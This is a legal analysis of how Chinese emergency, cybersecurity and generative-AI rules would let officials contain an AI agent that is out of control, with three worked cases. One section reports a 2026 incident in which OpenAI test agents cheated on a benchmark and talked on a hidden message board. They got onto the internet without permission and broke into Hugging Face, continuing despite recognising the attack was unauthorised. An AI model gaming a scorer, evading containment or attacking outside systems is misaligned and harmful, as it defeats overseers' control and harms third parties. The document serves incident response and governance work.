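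*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates events in which regaining control is "extremely costly" from those in which it is "impossible". It recommends containing and neutralising the AI in the first case, and investing in resilience, which means leaving the AI fewer things to attack, in the second. Shutdown powers are useful mainly in the first case.

### The two lists of emergency measures

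Articles 73 and 74 of the 2024 text of the Emergency Response Law list the measures. Each article requires the government in charge to take at least one measure on its list. The table compares these measures with what a response to an AI loss-of-control event might need. Neither list mentions AI, so the matches are inferences.

| Response | Article 73: natural disasters, accidents, health events | Article 74: social security incidents |
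|---|---|---|
| Stop a model or agent | Ban or restrict equipment; halt business that may make the harm spread | Control equipment in a specified area |
| Close a data centre | Close premises; seal off dangerous places | Control buildings in a specified area; seal off places |
| Cut its power | Not mentioned | Control electricity, fuel, gas and water in a specified area |
| Isolate a network | Not mentioned, but officials could ban the use of the equipment | Not mentioned, but officials could control the equipment |
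| Make cloud companies remove copies | Not mentioned, but officials must be able to "control the source of danger" | Not mentioned |
| Get expert help | Require people with particular skills to provide services | Not mentioned |

Article 73's list of measures is better suited to stopping an AI company. Its fourth item covers equipment, premises and business activity, and does not limit orders to a particular area. A government could order a developer to stop running a model anywhere in the government's jurisdiction, including in rented data centres. The sixth item could be just as valuable, because it lets the government call on the developer's engineers, who may be the only people who understand how the agent works.

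Most of the measures in Article 74 are directed at people. It lets officials separate armed or violent parties to a conflict, check identity papers, and cordon off government offices, broadcasters and embassies. It does not expressly authorize them to halt a business. Its last item allows other necessary measures, but only those that laws, administrative regulations or the State Council have laid down.

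A cybersecurity incident serious enough to be an emergency falls under Article 73, because the national plan that Xinhua published lists such incidents as accidents. Officials dealing with a runaway AI agent would therefore normally have power to halt business but no express power over electricity.

That gap is smaller than it looks, because a government that can ban the use of a company's servers can order the company to turn them off, and a cooperative company will do so more cleanly than a power cut would. Control of the power supply matters when the operator refuses or an AI agent has locked the operator out. Even then, cutting mains power may not be enough, since large data centres usually have batteries and generators. Article 74 suits this problem well because it covers generator fuel and the water that many data centres use for cooling.

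Article 73 probably allows officials to cut power to the dangerous equipment alone, because its second and fourth items end with "other control measures" and "other protective measures". Those phrases would be a poor basis for blacking out a district. The legislature mentioned electricity in the other list but not in this one, and Article 73 also tells governments to repair damaged power and communications systems, so its drafters evidently wanted to maintain the power supply. But the omission is weak evidence that the law forbids cutting power to a single building, because drafters thinking of floods and explosions had little reason to consider it.

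### Who can give the order

Articles 73 and 74 give these powers to governments, not to the ministries that coordinate the response. The CAC could lead the response to a cybersecurity incident and still need a provincial government, the State Council or an emergency command to order a data centre closed under Article 73.

If an agent has copies in Shanghai and Guizhou, neither government can close premises in the other's territory. Article 18 makes the next government above both responsible, or the governments one level above each jointly. For two provinces, that means the State Council. For two cities in different provinces, the two provincial governments could share the task and would have to set up a way to exchange information.

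Article 72 also requires the government, when it starts a response, to state the matter, the level, the measures and how long it expects them to last. The first three are manageable for an AI event, but the duration would be close to a guess because responders would not know how many copies of the system they had yet to find.

If a company ignores the order, Article 98 lets the authorities demand correction, but they can impose administrative penalties only if the refusal has serious consequences. Other laws on public order and crime may also apply. None of these penalties would stop an AI agent immediately, so officials might have to send people to the building to shut the agent down.

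### Restricting communications across an area

Article 60 of the Cybersecurity Law allows temporary measures such as restrictions on network communications in specified regions. The State Council must decide on or approve these measures, so a local government or the CAC cannot impose them alone.

The amended law is less clear about which events qualify. CSET's translation gives two grounds: safeguarding national security and public order, "or" addressing major social security incidents. On that wording, a grave threat to national security would be enough in any category. But the Chinese text has only a comma between the two phrases, so it can also be read to mean that officials may restrict communications only when they are handling a major social security incident and need to protect national security and public order.

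The narrower reading is safer to plan around. Every major social security incident threatens public order, so if public order were a sufficient ground by itself, the legislature would have had no reason to mention such incidents. On the wider reading, they could be an obvious example of the kind that statutes often name alongside a general rule.

On the narrower reading, officials cannot use the Cybersecurity Law's strongest power over networks in an event they class purely as a cybersecurity incident. This limit may be a side effect of the 2025 plan. The clause still refers to the old category, and a major cyberattack would have matched that wording under Huainan's 2020 classification.

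The State Council could overcome this in a severe crisis, since it approves the restriction and the texts don't bar officials from changing an event's category as they learn more. The need for approval could matter more than the category, because an agent can spread while officials wait for the State Council's decision.

Cutting off a region would also be a crude way to stop an agent. Copies outside the region would be unaffected, and copies inside it would keep running and could reconnect when the restriction ended. Hospitals, banks and the response teams would lose their connections too. The measure makes most sense if nearly all the copies are in one place and responders need a few hours to reach the machines.

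A single company can be disconnected under Article 57, without invoking Article 60. When a cybersecurity incident occurs, network operators can be required under Article 57 to take technical and other necessary measures to remove the danger and stop the harm from spreading. Isolating a server or blocking its outgoing traffic fits that description, and the article does not mention State Council approval.

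### Powers that need no emergency category

Article 57 applies to cybersecurity incidents of any size, so officials can use it before they have decided whether the event is an emergency, or when it clearly is not one. It could cover the developer, the companies whose systems an agent has entered and the cloud companies whose machines the agent uses, since all of them operate networks. Article 57 is probably the best basis for ordering a cloud company to suspend an account.

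Article 58 covers risks as well as incidents. If provincial or national departments find that a network poses a relatively significant security risk, they can summon the head of its operator, and the operator must then make the changes they require. This power would suit an AI laboratory with a security flaw in its sandbox, but it would be a strained basis for acting against a model that can explain how to make a pathogen.

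Under Article 27, operators must start their emergency plans and take remedial measures at once when an incident occurs. Fines for failing to do so start at 10,000 yuan and can reach 10 million yuan if, for example, critical infrastructure loses its main functions. Article 29 forbids anyone to give technical support to people they know are endangering cybersecurity. A cloud company could break this rule by continuing to serve a customer after learning that the customer was directing an agent's attacks.

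The Cybersecurity Law allows authorities to suspend a business as a penalty for particular violations, such as selling uncertified security equipment or failing to check users' identities, but losing control of an agent is not one of those violations.

The more direct power over public AI services is in the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC issued with other ministries. Article 21 lets the responsible authorities order a provider to suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the circumstances are serious. The authorities can use this power without an emergency, which makes it attractive for dealing with a chatbot that gives users dangerous instructions.

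This power has several weaknesses in a loss-of-control event. Officials must first identify a violation of the measures, and they can use the power only where other laws provide no penalty. The measures cover services offered to the public in China, so they exclude models that a laboratory develops and tests internally. Suspending a service also would not stop copies that no longer depend on it.

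Article 70 of the Work Safety Law lets supervising departments order a company with a major accident hazard to stop production or stop using equipment. If the company refuses and there is a real danger of an accident, the department can, with its head's approval, ask the electricity supplier to cut off the company's power. The department must normally give 24 hours' notice, except in an emergency that endangers production safety. The lack of a standard for "major" AI hazards would be an obstacle here too.

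The government can also restrict which AI systems its own offices use. In early 2026 many Chinese technology companies and local governments adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. CNCERT warned that the agent could misunderstand instructions and delete emails or core production data, and the industry ministry's vulnerability database listed unauthorised operations as a risk. According to Zhang and colleagues, central regulators quickly restricted the agent at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security. An industry alliance then advised organisations to monitor for abnormal behaviour and shut the agent down as soon as they found a risk.

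The OpenClaw case shows that regulators can act against an agent without first deciding which kind of emergency it might cause. But the regulators were telling state bodies to avoid a product that still obeyed its users most of the time, and the same methods might not work on private companies' servers or against software that was spreading.

### How much the category still matters

If a cooperative Chinese company ran the model on its own servers, the choice of category would make little difference to the shutdown. The company would probably stop the model before officials had decided whether to use Article 73. If it hesitated, Article 57 of the Cybersecurity Law would often be enough.

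Several other emergency powers apply in every category. Governments can requisition equipment, premises and vehicles under Articles 12 and 76 of the Emergency Response Law, which could give responders spare computers for analysing an intrusion. Under Article 83, they can demand information they need for the response, such as a cloud company's list of the accounts an agent has used. The police can also use Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law, which obliges network operators to give technical support to criminal and national security investigations. This partly makes up for the lack of a clause on expert help in Article 74 of the Emergency Response Law.

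The category matters more in three situations. The first is an event with no cybersecurity incident, such as trading agents that crash a market without damaging any network. Article 57 would not apply. A financial emergency falls under Article 74, which has no clause on halting a business. Officials would have to rely on financial regulation, or on the State Council's separate powers for emergencies that seriously disrupt the economy.

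If a company resists, officials would benefit from controlling its electricity, fuel and buildings, and Article 74 gives them that power without any argument about what "other measures" means. A criminal group is more likely to resist than a careless developer, so the law provides the harsher physical powers roughly where officials would most want them.

The third is an event too large for targeted orders to work. Area-wide restrictions may then depend on classifying it as a social security incident. Article 103 of the Emergency Response Law also provides for a state of emergency (紧急状态), a constitutional measure distinct from the ordinary "emergency" of Article 2. In any of the four categories, the National People's Congress Standing Committee or the State Council can decide to impose one if a particularly major emergency gravely threatens the country and ordinary measures cannot control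 it.

### Innocent customers of the same data centre

A data centre running one copy of an AI agent that is out of control may also host hospital records and payroll systems for many small firms. Closing it would stop those services along with that copy, so the proportionality rule in Article 10 of the Emergency Response Law becomes important.

In practice, this means starting with the narrowest step that would work. Suspending one account is better than disconnecting a server, which is better than shutting the building. Suspending a copy stops it from acting, as deletion would, but still lets investigators study it. An order to "remove" copies should therefore normally require the cloud company to first preserve the logs and an isolated copy.

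Proportionality can justify acting early. Under Article 10, officials weigh a measure against the harm an event *may* cause, so they can count the danger of further spread even if the losses so far are small. A milder measure is not an alternative if it is likely to fail. For example, if responders disconnect one server when the agent has already stolen the password for the next, they may need a much wider shutdown later. Officials will have to make this judgement with poor information, and the law gives no guidance on how sure they must be.

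Ending the measures may be just as difficult. Article 86 requires the government to lift the response once the threat is under control or gone. This is harder to confirm for an AI agent than for a fire, because engineers who have found 40 copies of the agent cannot easily prove that no others exist. The hospital would have good reason to demand its servers back long before the engineers were certain.

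Compensation depends on which power officials use. If they requisition a server and damage it, Article 12 requires fair and reasonable compensation. If they close a data centre under Article 73, a hospital affected by the closure has no equally clear claim to compensation, although Article 89 requires local governments to plan for relief and compensation afterwards.

### Copies abroad and open-weight models

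The Cybersecurity Law applies to networks "within the People's Republic of China", which in legal usage means the mainland and, as CSET's translator points out, excludes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. An agent could therefore escape these orders by moving from a data centre in Shenzhen to one in nearby Hong Kong, where mainland officials would need the local authorities' help.

If a copy is running in another country, China can ask for cooperation or try to block the connection. Under Article 52 of the Cybersecurity Law, the CAC can have prohibited information from outside the mainland blocked, and Article 20 of the Interim Measures allows technical measures against foreign AI services that break Chinese rules. Both provisions were written for content and services that reach Chinese users. Blocking might protect some Chinese systems from an agent whose servers are known, but the agent would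 keep running and could try again from an unblocked address.

An order to withdraw an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, does not disable existing copies. Somani and colleagues add that people can use and modify such models with little oversight, which makes problems harder to detect. Officials could tell Chinese download sites to remove the files, but that would only slow new users down.

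Even after a model's files are published, a running agent built on them needs a machine, electricity and usually a network connection, and officials can act against any of these that are in China. Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies that rent out computing power could monitor their own clusters for signs of an AI copying itself, and suspend its access to the hardware. This would work for both open and closed models, but not on a computer in somebody's home.

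When too many copies of an AI agent are beyond officials' reach, Gruetzemacher's advice on resilience becomes more useful than a shutdown order. Officials can also use Article 57 for this, because it allows them to make the operators of threatened networks remove the weaknesses that let the harm spread. If officials told ten thousand companies to fix the flaw an agent is using and change the passwords it has stolen, the copies abroad would keep running but would have fewer systems to spread to.

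## Three cases classified step by step

Of the three cases below, only the payment failure is clearly an emergency under Chinese law. A laboratory's finding about biological weapons is probably not one. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026 is borderline, because the AI agents got deep into the company's systems but did little measurable damage.

Each case goes through seven steps: whether there is an emergency, then the category, lead body, grade, deadline, powers and inquiry. A step is "settled" if the wording of the law or plan determines the answer, "arguable" if one reading is better but an official could reasonably choose another, and "open" if no text determines the answer.

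### Case one: a finding about biological weapons

Suppose a company in Shanghai tests an unreleased model. The biologists on the test team conclude that it would seriously help an untrained person make a pathogen. The model's weights are on the company's own servers, the logs contain no record of copying, and nobody outside the team has used the model.

This is better read as a hazard than as an emergency, because the testers have learned something but no event has occurred. That classification is arguable, since the definition of an emergency includes events that "may cause" serious harm.

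It is unclear which category applies. An official who had to pick one could justify public health, because the finding makes an outbreak more likely, or social security, because somebody would have to start that outbreak on purpose. Cybersecurity is the weakest choice, since no network or data has been harmed. Without a clear category, it is also unclear which body would lead. The CAC has warned about biological risks from AI, but its entry in the national plan covers only networks, data and information. The National Health Commission leads on health emergencies but does not supervise AI developers.

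The plan's section on risk prevention is more useful here than its list of categories. In the text Xinhua published, local authorities at county level and above are to investigate, assess and register hazard sources, hazard areas, epidemics and "biosecurity risks" (生物安全风险). A biosecurity risk doesn't have to be a place, so the phrase suits a model better than "hazard source" does. However, officials are to do this "according to the rules" (按规定), so they would need another legal basis to order the company to do anything.

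A finding that is only a hazard gets no grade, because the four levels rank emergencies. There is also no reporting deadline in hours, but Articles 35 and 60 of the Emergency Response Law require a prompt or immediate report if the finding counts as a possible emergency or an abnormal sign of one. Whether it does is arguable. The case for reporting is stronger if the company still plans to release the model.

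The government's powers are also arguable. It could try to order precautions under Article 33, if a model can count as a hazard source. It could not use the emergency measures in Article 73 before an event, and the rules on public AI services don't cover an unreleased model. The company can remove most of the danger itself by keeping the model private and restricting access to the weights.

No inquiry is required. Under the plan, local authorities must review the previous year's emergencies each year, but they would not have to include a hazard that never became an emergency. The finding could therefore leave no official record.

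The first classification would change the first 24 hours considerably:

- If the company treats the finding as a hazard, it can report to the local government on Monday morning, and officials can consult specialists under Article 62 the same day.
- If it treats the finding as a possible cybersecurity incident, it will see that no network has suffered harm and no threshold applies. It may then tell nobody.
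- If health officials take charge, they will look for patients and find none. They could stand down by the evening, although the model would be as capable as before.
- If the police take charge, they can guard the servers and check who has had access. That protects the weights well, but the testers may become reluctant to warn other laboratories that their models might have the same ability.

The most likely error is to assume that an event need not be reported if it isn't an emergency. A company lawyer could read Article 2, correctly conclude that there is no emergency, and not check whether the event must still be reported. The penalties encourage this, because the fine for ignoring a hidden danger applies only if a sufficiently serious emergency follows.

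Delaying the report could matter a great deal. If the logs showed on Tuesday that someone had stolen the weights, there would probably be an emergency after all, and officials told about the model on Monday would already know why the theft was dangerous.

### What happened at OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an AI agent has to break into software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It intended the agents to work separately and without open internet access, but many of them found a way to communicate, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

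The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared software repository |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; an OpenAI team notices such behaviour around this time |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator access to the repository; staff trace an alert to the test but advise that it need not stop |
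| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic crashes the repository; staff discover the takeover and begin repairs |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8–9 July | Agents set up a new message board and get back onto the internet |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 exposed Hugging Face user credentials and shares them |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
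| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to agents that have broken into its own research systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible |

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets and confirmed that its published software was clean. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

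Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement. By 16 July it knew that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not which model. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. The alert at OpenAI on 19 July came from separate activity inside its research systems, and staff did not at first connect it to the intrusion. They found the link on 20 July, after they and Hugging Face compared stolen credentials.

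OpenAI also brought in METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched in these tests never took part.

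In July, OpenAI said that the agents had gone to Hugging Face to get the test answers. METR later concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Most had already got the right answers by cheating, but believed the scorer would check how they had got them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

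OpenAI said the agents behaved this way because training had rewarded some forms of cheating, they rarely gave up, and they adopted goals from one another. Of the exercises they discussed on the message board, 93% were among 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. No human directed the attack. Some agents recognised in their reasoning that it was probably unauthorised but continued.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepted that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. It said the leaders handling the July outage had not known about the message board or understood why it mattered.

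METR's figures are approximate. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, had about 1,300 transcripts, and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents it described as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR said it knew of no important redactions beyond those it had marked. METR did not investigate OpenAI's own response, so the dates of the early alerts and the containment come only from OpenAI.

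### Case two: the same attack between two Chinese companies

Suppose the developer is in Beijing and the attacked platform is in Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province. Everything else happens as it did in July.

Whether this is an emergency is arguable. The agents did not alter any public models, and the platform kept running. But while the agents had administrator-level access, officials could reasonably have feared that they would tamper with software that thousands of other companies download. That supports calling the break-in an emergency until the platform has checked its software. Even then, the danger would not be over, because the agents were still active inside the developer's systems.

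The event clearly meets the definition of a cybersecurity incident because the agents attacked a network and took private data. If it is also an emergency, it belongs under accidents and disasters. A social security incident is a poor fit because nobody intended the attack. The staff who let the test continue in June knew that agents were moving around an internal network, but nothing published suggests that they knew of an attack on outsiders. A Chinese prosecutor would therefore find it hard to prove intent.

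The CAC would lead, which is also settled. The industry ministry might have a parallel role because of the stolen data. Its trial plan for data security incidents in industry and information technology, *工业和信息化领域数据安全事件应急预案（试行）*, covers cases where someone illegally obtains data and harms an organisation's lawful rights. The theft of the private code would qualify if the platform falls within the ministry's field.

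The grade is arguable, but on the published figures it would be only "ordinary", even though OpenAI called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident". Hugging Face has published no figures that reach the "relatively large" level in the final thresholds, as summarised in AnJie Broad's *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2025).

Officials could raise the incident's level in two ways. They could treat the stolen code and credentials as "important data", a legal class for data whose leak could endanger national security or the public interest. Or they could use the catch-all for other serious threats, citing the access the agents had gained instead of the damage they had done.

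If the incident is at least relatively large, the platform has four hours to tell Zhejiang's cyberspace office. If it is ordinary, the platform probably doesn't have to tell that office. AnJie Broad notes that the official reporting website has no option for ordinary incidents, but that the rules don't explicitly exempt them, so a cautious company might report anyway. In either case, the platform must report a suspected crime to the police.

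The developer's reporting deadline under the cybersecurity rules is unclear, because the damage was on another company's network. Its general duties under the Emergency Response Law could have started much earlier. Agents reaching the internet without permission is a plausible "abnormal situation", and an OpenAI team noticed this more than six weeks before the break-in. The takeover that staff found on 5 July is a stronger example, and came six days before agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers. A Chinese developer in that position should have reported the danger, though it could argue that it expected its repairs to work.

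Officials would clearly have power over both companies under Article 57 of the Cybersecurity Law. If the event is an emergency, they could also use Article 73 to order the developer to stop the model. Such an order would take time to carry out. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving this family of models, but then found another version still running on 29 July.

The need for an inquiry is arguable because it depends on the earlier steps. The government must hold a full inquiry after an emergency, while after an incident that is only reportable, the company submits a report within 30 days of resolving it. An official inquiry would need a wider scope than METR's, since one of its main subjects should be why the developer resumed testing on 7 July.

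The response in the first 24 hours would depend heavily on which authority learns of the incident first. Suppose the platform confirms the break-in at 09:00 on Monday 13 July. If it grades the incident as relatively large, the provincial cyberspace office knows by 13:00 but has no fixed deadline for telling the CAC. If the platform grades it as ordinary, the police may be the only authority that knows on the first day.

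A police investigation could have the advantage of reaching the developer sooner. Hugging Face's evidence included the name of one of OpenAI's servers. Police who found that name on Monday could have contacted OpenAI that day, a week before the company made the connection itself. But they would probably have approached OpenAI's engineers as suspects, just when Hugging Face needed their help.

If the developer's own crash caused a direct economic loss, it could be classified as a work-safety accident. The first report would then have been due earlier, on 5 July, because accidents of any grade must be reported within an hour. It would have gone to local work-safety officials, who might not have understood why agents passing notes to each other was a warning sign.

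The likely error in this case is treating one event as two. In Zhejiang, the platform would report an attack by an unknown hacker, while in Beijing the developer would record a server problem. This is close to what happened between 16 and 20 July, when both companies were dealing with the same agents without knowing it. If both incidents were graded as ordinary, the CAC might receive neither report and so be unable to match them.

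### Case three: payments stop in two provinces

Suppose a payment clearing system that serves banks in Hunan and Hubei stops completely at 10:00 on a weekday and works again at 12:40. During those 160 minutes, 3.2 million people and 60,000 businesses cannot make or receive payments. The direct losses are 30 million yuan.

Technicians trace the failure to AI agents running an open-weight model on rented servers, and nobody can find out who started the agents. Assume also that the authorities have designated the payment system as critical information infrastructure.

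This event is an emergency because it is sudden, needs an immediate response, and harms millions of people, which is "serious social harm" on any sensible reading.

The category is arguable. The agents harmed a network and the business that depends on it, which makes this a cybersecurity incident and therefore an accident. Wujin's older criteria support that classification. But the event could also be a criminal case if somebody sent the agents, or a financial emergency, which would be the better description if frightened customers began to empty their bank accounts.

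The category determines which body leads. The CAC leads on a cybersecurity incident, and the MPS nominally leads if this is a financial or criminal emergency. It is less clear who would command the response on the ground. Under the text that Xinhua published, when an emergency crosses administrative boundaries, either the areas involved respond jointly or the Party committee and government above them take command. For two provinces, the level above is the central leadership. The plan does not explain how to choose between a joint response and command from above.

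Several grading scales apply. The central bank's own reporting rules have covered payment and clearing since 1 August 2025, according to MLex's *China starts new cybersecurity reporting measures for financial institutions* (2025). In July 2026 the financial regulator published draft rules for banks and insurers. Han Kun Law Offices' *筑安于数* (2026) compares the two sets of thresholds.

| Scale | Thresholds | Result in this case |
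|---|---|---|
| CAC: complete failure of critical infrastructure | Major after 1 hour, particularly major after 6 | Major |
| CAC: direct loss | Major above 20 million yuan, particularly major above 100 million | Major |
| Central bank: people affected | Major from 1 million, particularly major from 10 million | Major |
| Central bank: organisations affected | Relatively large from 5,000, major from 100,000 | Relatively large |
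| Draft for banks and insurers: outage in two or more provinces | Major from 30 minutes, particularly major from 3 hours | Major |
| Work safety: direct loss | Relatively large from 10 million yuan, major from 50 million | Relatively large |
| Financial emergency | Graded under separate rules | No known national figure |

The grade is therefore "major" if officials treat the event as a cybersecurity incident. The CAC's final outage limits are stricter than those in its 2023 draft. A complete failure of critical infrastructure now becomes "relatively large" after 10 minutes instead of 30, and "major" after one hour instead of two. If the payment system were not critical infrastructure, the loss of 30 million yuan would still make the incident "major", but officials might need days to get a reliable figure for the loss.

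If the outage had lasted twenty minutes longer, it would have been "particularly major" under the draft for banks and insurers but still "major" under the CAC's rules. The draft was not in force when Han Kun wrote in late July. It covers banks, insurers and financial holding companies, so it would clearly apply to the banks but less clearly to a separate company that ran the payment system.

The deadlines for the victim's operator are settled. It must report within an hour to the police and to the authority that protects critical infrastructure. In China Law Library's translation, the process starts when the operator becomes aware of the incident, so the report would be due at about 11:00. The central bank also expects a short report within an hour, a written one within 24 hours, and updates at least every two hours for a major incident. If the agents took data from a bank, that bank would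 have to report the theft to the financial regulator within two hours, whatever the grade.

Nobody has an equally clear duty to report on the agents themselves. The companies renting out the servers are network operators under the cybersecurity rules, but their own networks may have suffered no harm. The developer that published the model may not know it is being used this way.

Officials have clear legal powers over machines in China. Under Article 57 of the Cybersecurity Law, they can order the payment operator to close the flaw and the server companies to suspend the accounts. They can also use Article 73 if they classify the event as an accident. But there is no operator they can order to stop the agents everywhere, and they cannot reach copies abroad. Cutting network communications across the two provinces would also stop the payments that officials were trying to restore.

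The payment company must send the central bank a final report within 10 working days of resolving the incident. If it can't finish in time, it must send a preliminary report and should normally complete the final one within 40 working days. It must also report to the cyberspace authorities within 30 days. A government inquiry is also required and must try to establish the cause, which will be difficult without the agents' instructions or access to whoever ran them. The investigators might put most of the blame on the payment company simply because it is the only organisation they can question in detail.

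If the event were classified as a cybersecurity incident, responders would spend the first day mainly on finding the flaw, suspending the accounts and warning other payment companies. A financial classification would bring in people who can supply cash and reassure customers. The 2025 rules on major and urgent matters from the central bank's Hunan branch, *湖南省金融机构重大、紧急事项报告办法*, already require city branches to promptly report bank runs and similar events if these have a major effect on society and could create regional or systemic risk. But if the financial authorities stood down when payments resumed at 12:40, the agents could attack again in the afternoon.

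If police treated the event as a criminal case, they would investigate the people who rented the servers. It would be sensible to look for a gang, and they might find one. But if officials also classified the whole emergency as a social security incident, they could not use Article 73's power to halt a business, and the Emergency Response Law's duty to issue a colour-coded warning would not apply.

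The most likely mistake is to assume that somebody must be directing the agents. Hugging Face's first disclosure shows how natural this assumption is. The company considered whether the attacker had used a hosted model with its safeguards disabled or an unrestricted open-weight model. Four days later, OpenAI discovered that its own tests were responsible. Responders should not wait until a suspect is identified before working to stop the agents.

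### Results of the three cases

| Step | Case one: laboratory finding | Case two: break-in at a platform | Case three: payment failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency? | Probably not (arguable) | Probably yes while the agents had access (arguable) | Yes (settled) |
| Category | None clearly fits (open) | Cybersecurity incident, under accidents and disasters if an emergency (settled) | Cybersecurity incident, under accidents and disasters (arguable) |
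| Lead body | None named (open) | CAC (settled) | CAC if a cybersecurity incident (arguable); choice of command across two provinces (open) |
| Grade | None while it is only a hazard (settled) | Ordinary on published figures, possibly higher (arguable) | Major as a cybersecurity incident (settled) |
| Deadline | Prompt or immediate report, with no limit in hours (arguable) | Platform: 4 hours if relatively large or above (settled); developer: unclear (open) | Payment operator: 1 hour (settled); others: unclear (open) |
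| Powers | Precautions under Article 33 (arguable) | Article 57 of the Cybersecurity Law (settled); Article 73 if an emergency (arguable) | Orders to operators in China (settled); no means of stopping copies abroad (open) |
| Inquiry | None required (settled) | Government inquiry if an emergency (arguable) | Required (settled), but responsibility may remain unclear (open) |
| Most likely error | Treating "not an emergency" as "nothing to report" | Treating one event as two | Assuming that a person is directing the agents |
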